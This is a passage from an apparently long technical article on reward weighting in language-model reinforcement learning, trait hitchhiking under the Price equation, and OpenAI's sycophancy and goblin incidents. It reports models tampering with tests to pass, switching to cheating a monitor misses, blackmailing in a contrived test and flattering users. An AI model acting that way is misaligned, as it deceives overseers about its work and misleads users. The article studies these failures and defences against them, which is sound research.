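| Plain sum | 50 : 50 | 20 : 80 |
| Inverse standard deviation | 80 : 20 | 50 : 50 |
| Standard deviation, after normalising | 20 : 80 | 20 : 80 |
| Coefficient of variation, with GRPO | 67 : 33 | 33 : 67 |
| Coefficient of variation, with GDPO | 67 : 33 | 67 : 33 |
| Distance from maximum, γ = 0.75 | 76 : 24 | 76 : 24 |

Stage-aware weighting computes the same weights with GRPO and GDPO, but length has twice as much influence as correctness under one method and half as much under the other. The gradient-based rule is omitted because gradients can't be calculated from means and spreads alone.

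Experiments have not shown which rule is best. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and for staying within a length limit. They reported an average mathematics accuracy of 42.2% for their rule, 39.0% for the plain sum and 13.4% for GDPO, which fell below the untrained model's 25.8%. When Wang and colleagues put several methods into one codebase and trained a different model, GDPO reached 42.6% and Jiang's rule 40.0%. A reversal this large suggests that the model and the training setup matter at least as much as the weighting rule. Both papers evaluated only qualities that their rewards covered.

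Besides using the topic score from training, Li and colleagues compared summaries with human-written references and had GPT-4.1 choose between pairs of summaries. On news articles, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's summaries to the untrained model's in 79 or 69 of 100 pairs, depending on the order in which it saw them. Two authors also read 200 summaries and found no padding with topic words. These checks support the topic reward, but the main comparisons vary the rewards rather than the weighting rule.

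### Weights that enforce a limit

A developer may not care how a term ranks against the others as long as it stays within some limit. Constraint methods start from the limit and let the run find the weight. If g is the measured rate of violations and ε the permitted rate, the weight λ on the penalty changes after each step by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(g-\varepsilon),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\big).$$

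The weight rises while the model exceeds the limit, falls while it complies, and can reach zero. In the coding example, requiring 90% of responses to pass the length check would shift weight towards length, whereas three of the rules in the table give correctness more weight. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), which applies such a rule to spatial reasoning about images, notes that fixed weights have no mechanism for enforcing a threshold, even with separate normalisation. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which describes a system that suggests image edits, adapts the weights on length and diversity and keeps the other three fixed.

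*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem that arises when this update is combined with GRPO. In groups that contain violations, a larger penalty weight increases the shared denominator σ_R and shrinks the contribution of every other term. Groups without violations are unaffected, so adjusting one weight also changes how much the other terms count across the batch. The paper's solution is to normalise each term separately, as in GDPO. In tests on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, this kept models closer to the limits while maintaining or improving task performance.

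*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) reports the most thorough test. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A second model estimated both rates from the responses, but it estimated that 18% of harmless requests were refused when the labelled rate was 2%. Because the estimate was above the 10% limit, the weight on refusals rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 over 80 steps. This pushed the model to refuse less, although it already refused very few harmless requests.

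This follows from the update rule. When the weight settles between its bounds, the measured rate equals ε, so the true rate equals ε − b, where b is the scorer's error. Here the true rate would have to be 10% − 16% = −6%, which is impossible, so the weight would rise until it hit its cap. Han corrected the scores with about 200 labelled responses per question, and the weight on refusals then stayed near zero. On 1,037 unseen harmful prompts, averaged over three runs, the model gave harmful help 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.6% with the uncorrected scores and 8.9% with ordinary GRPO and no limits.

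The method also failed under ordinary GRPO normalisation, for a different reason. On a harmful prompt, harm is the only term that varies, so normalisation cancels its weight. The weight climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 because the model still exceeded the limit, but the increase didn't change the model's behaviour, and the rate of harmful help was 10.2%.

Han also compared an adaptive weight with a fixed weight near its final value, a control that most papers on adaptive weights lack. In one run with corrected scores, the adaptive weight on harm ended at 2.09 and the rate of harmful help was 7.1%. Holding the weight at 2 throughout gave 9.7%. This hints at path dependence, meaning that the result depends on how the weight changes during training as well as on its final value, but with one run per condition the difference could be chance.

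The evaluation went beyond the training reward and included checks of the responses by an independent judge and a human annotator. Scores on a test of general ability stayed the same, and harmful help on HADES, a set of attacks absent from training, fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. The refusal rate on 100 held-out harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0% but stayed within the limit.

### When the measurement misleads

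Han's biased scorer shows an adaptive weight responding to something that wasn't happening. Rules based on spread face a similar risk, because they cannot distinguish disagreement between good and bad responses from random error in the scoring. Wang and colleagues measured this by setting the length reward to zero for randomly chosen responses. Corrupting 10% of them changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. At 30%, with one run per method, the losses compared with clean training were:

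| Method | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| GDPO, fixed weights | 5.9 |
| Standard deviation (Jiang and colleagues) | 10.2 |
| Coefficient of variation (He and colleagues) | 2.3 |
| Distance from maximum, γ = 0.25 | 2.7 |
| Distance from maximum, γ = 0.75 | 2.1 |

Clean training had gained 9.9 to 11.7 points, so Jiang's rule lost nearly all of that gain. The formulas explain part of the pattern. If the length reward would be at its maximum without the corruption and 32% of answers are correct, the corrupted term gets half the weight under GDPO and Jiang's rule, 35% under the distance rule with γ = 0.75, and 31% under the coefficient of variation. Adapting the weights can therefore either reduce or increase the damage from noise. The formulas don't explain why Jiang's rule did so much worse than GDPO, and repeated runs would show whether the difference is real.

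Stage-aware weighting also depends on where zero falls on a reward's scale. If a judge gives scores of 1 and 2 equally often, the coefficient of variation is 0.33. Subtracting 1 from every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but raises the coefficient to 1. He and colleagues shift rewards that can be negative and say that this preserves the order of the terms. But a shift can change that order. In this example, subtracting 1 moves the judge's score from below a second term with a coefficient of 0.5 to above it.

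A newly discovered shortcut could attract weight in the same way as real progress. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a shortcut that satisfies an auxiliary term spreads from 1% of responses to 95%. Under two of the rules, applied to separately normalised scores, the auxiliary term's share of the weight would be:

| Responses using the shortcut | Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation |
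|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 30% |

The coefficient of variation rule gives the shortcut the most weight when it is rare. The weight then falls as the shortcut spreads, but the model may already have learned the habit. The standard deviation rule increases the shortcut's weight until half the responses use it. The gradient-based rule can favour a shortcut even when it conflicts with the main objective. If the shortcut's gradient is twice as long as that of correctness and the two point 120 degrees apart, u is 3 for the shortcut and 0 for correctness, in units of the squared length of the correctness gradient. At η/μ = 0.1, the shortcut's weight would grow by 35% relative to correctness in a single step. These cases follow only from the formulas, and none of the experiments above tracked a shortcut and its weight together. Jiang and colleagues did find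 that response lengths oscillated more under their rule than under fixed weights, which they attribute to more aggressive optimisation of the length reward.

Changing weights also make the total score hard to interpret. Suppose correctness rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the length score from 0.8 to 0.9, while the rule moves the weights from 50:50 to 80:20. The total falls from 0.50 to 0.42, although the model has improved on both terms. A developer who stops training when the total peaks, or keeps the checkpoint with the highest total, would pick the worse model. Scoring every checkpoint with the same fixed weights avoids this error.

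## How training changes traits that no reward names

An adaptive rule can respond only to the reward terms it measures, but training also changes traits that no term scores. For example, Agarwal and colleagues' tool-using agents stopped writing explicit safety checks, and R1-Zero began to mix languages. The public saw similar changes in ChatGPT, which flattered users and overused words for creatures. An equation from evolutionary biology describes such changes exactly, and an approximate extension of it estimates how much each reward weight contributes.

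### The Price equation

To follow a trait through training, a developer can give every response y to a prompt x a score s(x, y), such as 1 if the response double-checks its answer and 0 if it doesn't. This score depends only on the text, so it stays the same however the policy changes. Let T_t be the average score of the responses that the policy produces at step t. An update multiplies the probability of each response by

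$$\omega_t(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)},$$

which is above 1 for responses that became more likely. The new average is the old one with each response counted ω times, so T_{t+1} = E_t[ω_t s]. Because the new probabilities still sum to one, the average of ω_t is 1. Subtracting the old average therefore gives

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s).$$

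An update changes the average level of a trait by exactly the covariance between the trait and how much the update reinforced each response. Suppose half of all responses double-check, and an update makes those responses 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.05, so the share that double-checks rises from 50% to 55%.

George Price published the Price equation in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive it for language models and call the rise or fall of a trait that the reward does not target *trait hitchhiking*. They compare this to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's experiment, in which he bred foxes only for tameness and within a few generations some also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

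The first test was a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A hidden quality set each response's chance of a reward. The trait had no effect on the reward, but the researchers varied how common it was among high-quality responses. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it accompanied high quality and declined when it accompanied poor quality, although the reward was the same in every run. A trait that no response shows cannot covary with anything, so it cannot spread this way.

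### One trait under several rewards

Soubki and colleagues consider a single reward. Extending the equation to a mixture takes an approximation that is not in their paper. Suppose an update is small and multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + ηA, where A is the advantage and η a small step size. For one prompt, GRPO's advantage is the weighted sum of the centred rewards divided by σ_R, so

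$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,s) = \frac{\eta}{\sigma_R}\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,s).$$

Each reward term pushes the trait up or down in proportion to its weight times its covariance with the trait.

Take a hypothetical model that double-checks in half of its responses to each prompt. Those responses are correct 16 percentage points more often than the others, but they stay within a length limit 40 points less often. For a yes-or-no trait that half the responses have, the covariance is a quarter of the difference, which gives +0.04 with correctness and −0.10 with the length term. The weight on correctness is 1. Leaving out the common factor η/σ_R, the push on double-checking is:

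| Length weight | From correctness | From length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 0.4 | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

Lowering the length weight from 0.6 to 0.2 turns a decline in double-checking into an increase of the same size. A developer might make that change because the answers had become too short, without thinking about double-checking.

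The push can also reverse while the weights stay constant. Once 98% of responses meet the length limit, the length term hardly varies. Even if every response over the limit double-checks, the covariance is only −0.01. At a weight of 0.6, the total push would be at least +0.034, provided half the responses still double-check and the link with correctness has not changed. Double-checking would decline early in the run and recover later, which an observer could easily mistake for the effect of a weight schedule.

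Separate normalisation changes the length weight at which the push changes sign, because it divides each covariance by the standard deviation of its own term. If 20% of the responses are correct and half meet the length limit, the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.5. The push is then 0.10 − 0.20w, where w is the length weight, so it changes sign at a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.4. At a weight of 0.45, double-checking would become less common under GRPO and more common under GDPO.

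These covariances are calculated over responses to the same prompt, since GRPO also compares responses within a prompt. If a model double-checks mainly on easy problems, double-checking will correlate with correct answers across the dataset, but that correlation alone won't make training increase double-checking. A correlation calculated over all logged responses can therefore have the wrong sign.

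The approximation also wrongly assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response independently. All of a model's responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes responses to other prompts. In the next experiment, this spreads a habit to prompts on which the habit always fails.

### Learning to follow wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options, and rewarded it only for correct answers. In five versions of the training, each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. The team ran each version three times. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used eight responses to each of 16 new questions.

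The trait was sycophancy, here meaning only that the model follows a user's wrong suggestion. The team measured it by asking the model 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint, and calculating how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint was for that option. The measure is 0 if the hint makes no difference and 1 if the model always follows it.

The second column of the table is a calculation for a model that guesses at random, and it gives the covariance between choosing the hinted option and being correct. The third column describes the trained models:

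| Training hints that were right | Covariance for a guessing model | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.04 | Near zero |
| 25% | 0 | Near zero |
| 50% | +0.06 | Model follows almost all |
| 75% | +0.13 | Model follows almost all |
| 90% | +0.16 | Model follows almost all |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance. Models developed the habit only when hints were more reliable than that. Models trained without hints also ended near zero.

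The covariance of +0.06 in the middle row averages two opposite effects. Following the hint has a covariance with the reward of +0.19 when the hint is right and −0.06 when it is wrong. Training on prompts with wrong hints therefore discouraged the model from following them, yet it ended up following nearly all of them. Presumably the model could not tell right hints from wrong ones, so the larger effect of the right hints carried over to the wrong ones. To predict from the covariances whether training will strengthen or weaken a habit, a developer would have to average over all the prompts on which the model treats the habit as the same behavior.

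Following hints is also an unusual hitchhiking trait because following a good hint produces the right answer, whereas floppy ears do not make a fox tame. In this way, the habit resembles the shortcuts that models find under format and length rewards. It is untargeted because the reward never compared the answer with the hint. A stronger model that could already do the arithmetic would have gained much less from the hints.

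### Traits inside the model

A trait can also be internal to the model. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K for 20 updates, again rewarding only correct answers. They tracked the activity of the model's twelfth layer with a *sparse autoencoder*, which split it into 32,768 features that each respond to some pattern in the text. They scored each response on a feature by taking the feature's highest activation anywhere in the response.

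The team chose 15 features before training began. Five had the strongest positive correlations with correctness (0.25 to 0.27), five had the strongest negative correlations (−0.37 to −0.40), and five controls had almost none. The team trained only layers after the twelfth, so the same text always produced the same activity in the twelfth layer and therefore the same scores.

The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the controls changed little. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates. Correctness in the training batches kept rising, from 16% in the first three to 63% in the last three, so the model was still learning after the features levelled off. Across three runs, the step-by-step changes the team calculated from the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the changes they measured directly.

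When training can alter the layer under observation, the same text may score differently after an update. The full equation then has a second part:

$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t].$$

The first part, *selection*, comes from the model producing different texts, and the second, *transmission*, from it representing the same text differently. In a matched experiment that trained every layer, transmission was on average 55% as large as the total change for the positively correlated features and 2% as large for the negatively correlated ones.

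Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature's average by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so its measured level fell by about 0.05. This happened in all three runs, and fresh samples confirmed the signs of both effects. Someone who watched only the average would have concluded that training was selecting against the feature. A developer who uses a fixed internal detector to watch for deception would face the same problem, because a changed reading could mean either that the model behaves differently or that the detector no longer fits the model. Soubki and colleagues recommend rechecking such detectors as training proceeds.

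### Accounting for a change and predicting it

In the hint experiment, the change that Soubki and colleagues calculated from the equation ended within 0.033 of the measured change. Close agreement was expected because the equation is an identity and the calculation uses probabilities from the model after each update, which leaves sampling error as almost the only possible source of disagreement. The experiments show that several hundred to a couple of thousand responses per step are enough to estimate the covariance well. They do not show that anyone could have predicted which traits would spread, and Soubki and colleagues themselves describe the equation as a means of accounting rather than forecasting.

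Forecasting a trait over many steps would require a rule for how the covariances change, which the paper doesn't provide. For a single step, the mixture formula can give a rough forecast. The advantages and trait scores are both available before the update, so a developer could log each reward term's covariance with a trait to see which term is pushing the trait up or down. Both of the paper's language-model experiments used a single reward, so they didn't test this use of the formula.

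Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (early December 2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it across reinforcement-learning pipelines. Its researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aim to find the pressure behind a misaligned trait so that developers can address the cause. A trait's covariance with total reinforcement shows only that the trait became more common. Splitting that covariance by reward term, as the mixture formula does, is a simple step toward finding the cause.

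Intuition is a poor substitute for measuring how training changes other traits. A research group fine-tuned models to have more or less of each of 24 traits, recorded how the other traits changed, and invited outsiders to predict the results. The contest's organiser, megasilverfist (2026), reports in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* that the best predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the measured changes, which was clearly better than chance but well below the highest possible score of 0.85. The group used supervised fine-tuning, so side effects of reinforcement learning could be easier or harder to predict.

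### Which stage of training is responsible

A trait that appears after reinforcement learning may have arisen earlier. CantoneseLLM v2, for example, learned to produce empty reasoning blocks from the examples it imitated. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) that a version of Gemini with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning already expressed negative emotion, was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

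The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher model that wrote the training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but leaving out the prompts did not. The original teacher's other examples apparently also carried the trait, even where no filter could find it. A developer who compared only the finished model with the base model might have blamed the reward for these traits.

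The training stage matters for the sensitivity to graders that Højmark and colleagues saw growing in o3. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, so outsiders can test what that stage changed. vigji (2026) attempted a replication on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. The two models differ in size, data and length of training, any of which might explain the different results, but the replication suggests that rewarding correct answers does not always make a model more sensitive to graders.

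The evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause is stronger for odd language in a model's reasoning. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that training on rewards that a program can check permits unlimited drift away from ordinary language, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In the paper's experiments, drift appeared when a model had to learn a kind of reasoning that its base model could not produce. These results fit the earlier formulas, in which no term preserves plain language if it doesn't affect the reward, and training makes unusual language more common if it accompanies successful reasoning.

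Koller also proves that a developer cannot limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. Keeping a model's reasoning readable, so that people can monitor the model through it, would therefore limit the reward too. The loss need not always be large, though. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward lowered R1's performance only slightly.

### How cheating spreads

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) studies how cheating develops in a task where the model must write code to solve an arithmetic puzzle but can also tamper with the test that scores the code. The researchers can measure how often the model cheats by comparing the test result with whether the solution is mathematically correct. When as little as 1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples contained cheating, the model learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it to tasks outside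 the original domain.

The Price equation predicts this amplification. A cheating response nearly always passes the test, so in any group where honest attempts often fail, cheating has a large positive covariance with the reward. The contaminated examples mattered because they put a few cheating responses into the early rollouts, where training could reinforce them.

The spread to other tasks is harder to explain. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to exploit their rewards also became misaligned in broader ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The mixture formula cannot predict this spread, since a prompt that never appears in training has no rollouts and no advantages. The Price equation still holds on such prompts because the probabilities of responses to them change,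 but that change comes entirely through the shared parameters.

One explanation is that training strengthens a general character that the model already associates with the narrow misbehaviour. On this view, a model that cheats comes to act like an assistant that cheats, and it might behave better if it had learned to see the cheating as harmless. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a version of this idea by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The reinforcement learning used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected outputs. The documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment. Either the explanation is wrong or, as the paper's title suggests, the documents gave the model only a shallow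 belief.

### How good conduct spreads

If a narrow bad habit can change a model's general conduct, a narrow good one might too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and avoidance of unnecessary risk. They had a language model write difficult conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for scoring the replies. These conversations replaced 5% of a standard mixture of reinforcement-learning tasks. They trained a comparison model on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computation.

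The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, the difference was statistically significant for 30 of the improvements and for three evaluations where the model did worse. The evaluations cover deception, cheating and similar failings, so many of them measure something close to a trait that the training rewarded. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a trained trait can spread to new settings than that training one trait changes another.

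A stricter version of the experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. The model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and 14 of the gains were significant. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, even though the health conversations contained nothing like those tasks. The gain of 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment could have been due to chance.

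To separate the effect of the conversations from that of the rewards, the team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original training had improved results on seven. The wider change therefore depended on what the reward favoured, not just on the conversations about difficult situations.

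The trained model's good conduct also seemed harder to undo. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on health evaluations fell by 0.25 and the trained model's by 0.12. After further training on bad medical advice, the trained model's score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not gone through this stage. That model had no reinforcement learning at all at this stage, so, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

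OpenAI did not publish its training data, but Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiments with open models and their own data. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, 100 steps of GRPO reproduced the improvement in unfamiliar fields, the gains on alignment benchmarks and the resistance to harmful prompts. The effects were much weaker in the other models they tested. They suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

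### Penalising a trait or removing it

If training is spreading an unwanted trait, the simplest response is to penalize it. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting λs from the reward, where s is the trait's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. This adds −λ Var(s) to the push in the mixture formula. For a yes-or-no trait, the total push becomes negative once λ exceeds the trait's lead, which is how much more weighted reward responses with the trait get on average than responses without it. In the double-checking example with a length weight of 0.2, the lead is 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, so any λ above 0.08 would make double-checking decline.

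The penalty is a new auxiliary reward, so it also affects every trait that accompanies the one it targets. For instance, a length penalty can make a model overconfident if its careful, hedged answers tend to be longer. The penalty also applies only to what its detector recognises. Suppose 40% of responses contain cheating that a monitor catches and 2% contain cheating that it misses. Penalising the detected cheating lowers the group's average reward, which raises the advantage of all other responses, including those with undetected cheating.

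Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, observed this substitution in an 8-billion-parameter model on the Countdown-Code task. Their monitor detected only one of several ways to cheat. When they penalised that one, the model switched to another, which it used in about a quarter of its responses. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who trusted the monitor would have believed that the model no longer cheated.

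Their alternative, GRAFT, controls where in the model learning happens and leaves the reward unchanged. Before training, the researchers add two sets of new parameters. When the monitor flags a response, the update changes only the set they plan to discard. Other responses update both sets. After training, they delete the first set, which removes whatever the model learned there. To keep the model working after the deletion, they also do some training with only the permanent set switched on, ideally on tasks where cheating is impossible.

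On Countdown-Code, deleting the parameters reduced all kinds of cheating to nearly zero, and the model solved more puzzles honestly than it had before training. The kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never developed during the run, probably because the detectable kind still earned its full reward, so the model gained little by looking for another. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the team's smaller test environments the model did cheat undetected throughout training, and deleting the parameters still suppressed that cheating. The researchers suggest that the deleted parameters had absorbed a more general tendency to cheat, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

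GRAFT often leaves a model somewhat worse at the intended task than a penalty does. Responses that the monitor doesn't flag also update the temporary parameters, so some useful learning can be lost when those parameters are removed. If the model cheats in every response during training, it has no honest responses to reinforce. The method can also fail outright when undetected cheating has too little in common with the detected kind. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments used small models and simple monitors. They also chose tasks on which penalties were known to backfire, so the results don't show how often penalties backfire in ordinary training.

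Developers can combine the two methods, using a monitor they trust for a penalty and a less reliable one to decide which parameters to update. But both methods need a detector for the trait, so neither helps with a trait that nobody has noticed.

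## Two cases from deployed products

OpenAI has described two unwanted traits that reached ChatGPT's users before the company had a test for either. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with them too readily. From November 2025, successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI attributes both traits to reward signals, but its accounts include no control run without the suspected signal, so the explanations rest partly on inference.

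### A new reward in GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff often test many small changes to ChatGPT's training process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

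The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment and publishes no measurement of either signal's influence.

The explanation is plausible, since a new term can dilute the others even if nobody lowers their weights. Changes that look harmless one at a time can also combine to reverse which answers training favors. Suppose flattering answers earn 0.10 less reward than other answers, and each of three changes to the reward raises their score by 0.04. After any one change, flattering answers still earn 0.06 less, so training discourages them, but after all three they earn 0.02 more.

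Lambert (2025), in an outside analysis titled *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts more of the blame on the new signal itself. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up. Restoring the primary reward's influence should fix the problem if OpenAI is right, but if Lambert is right, a smaller weight on the ratings might only delay it, as a smaller auxiliary weight did in Li, Woo and colleagues' experiments.

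### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The new reward also used thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up could do well in the A/B tests without giving better answers.

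Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company says that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports instead that the team responsible for the model's tone found the version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway, after A/B tests showed that HH brought users back more often. Choosing between models by how often users return can favour flattery, whatever reward was used to train them.

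OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The restoration took about a day and removed all the training changes together, so nobody could tell from any improvement which change had caused the problem. The Decoder reports that the restored version, from March, had sycophancy problems of its own, which the April changes can't have caused.

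One early explanation was the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes an OpenAI employee who said the launch prompt had had unintended effects. That prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe". Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled this phrase out as the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. In its first official explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It raised the idea of a weakened primary reward only in the later, fuller account.

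OpenAI later scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main non-reasoning model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new reward. The card also gives no score for the version withdrawn in April, so the size of the original change remains unknown.

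### How a personality reward favoured goblins

The second case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company had looked into verbal habits because users complained that the model was overfamiliar. It did not find the increase especially alarming until GPT-5.4 produced a larger one.

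This time, the mentions were concentrated in one optional personality, Nerdy. Its system prompt specified a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The habit was strongest in the Nerdy personality, but that doesn't show that a reward caused it. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. However, a playful prompt could also have led the model to use a fashionable word more often, and people who chose the Nerdy personality may have talked more about fantasy games.

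In a better test, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same task during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored responses with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Soubki and colleagues showed that untargeted traits spread through this kind of covariance between a trait and reinforcement.

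The percentage doesn't show how large the preference was or how many datasets OpenAI examined. For example, 16 of 21 datasets would give 76.2%. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favour the creature words about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out from the others, so the probability of a chance finding is somewhat higher than 1.3%. Still, the reward came from the same personality that produced most of the goblins, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the finding were due to chance.

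The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked mentions during training in responses with and without that prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, mentions might quadruple in both cases, from 1% to 4% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it.

We would expect equal relative growth if training made the words more likely in general, because adding the same amount to a rare word's log-odds under every prompt multiplies its frequency by about the same factor. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. However, another reward that favoured creature words under all prompts could have produced the same pattern. A run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this.

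### Spread through reused training data

OpenAI also describes how the habit could pass from one model to the next. A reward for playful style favours some responses that happen to mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and developers reuse some of its responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model that imitates those examples learns the habit without being rewarded for it. If it then goes through reinforcement learning with the same reward, it already produces more responses that mention goblins, so there are more of them for the reward to reinforce.

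This differs from path dependence within a run, because the effect of an old reward persists in a dataset after the reward is removed. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin", but it doesn't say what share of the data they made up or which model wrote them. Even a small share might matter, as a small share of cheating examples did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments.

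OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If all Nerdy users had switched to the default personality and then seen goblin mentions at the default rate, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The drop could therefore have happened without any change in the model's training.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. The reused examples are one likely source of the habit. The Nerdy reward may be another, since a model can be trained on a personality's reward even if users are never offered that personality. OpenAI says it removed the reward from training but doesn't say whether it did so in time for GPT-5.5.

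The company also filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, its investigation had added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, but had found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Such a filter catches only the words on its list, so other effects of the same playful style could remain. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention these or any other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

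### Teaching goblins to small models

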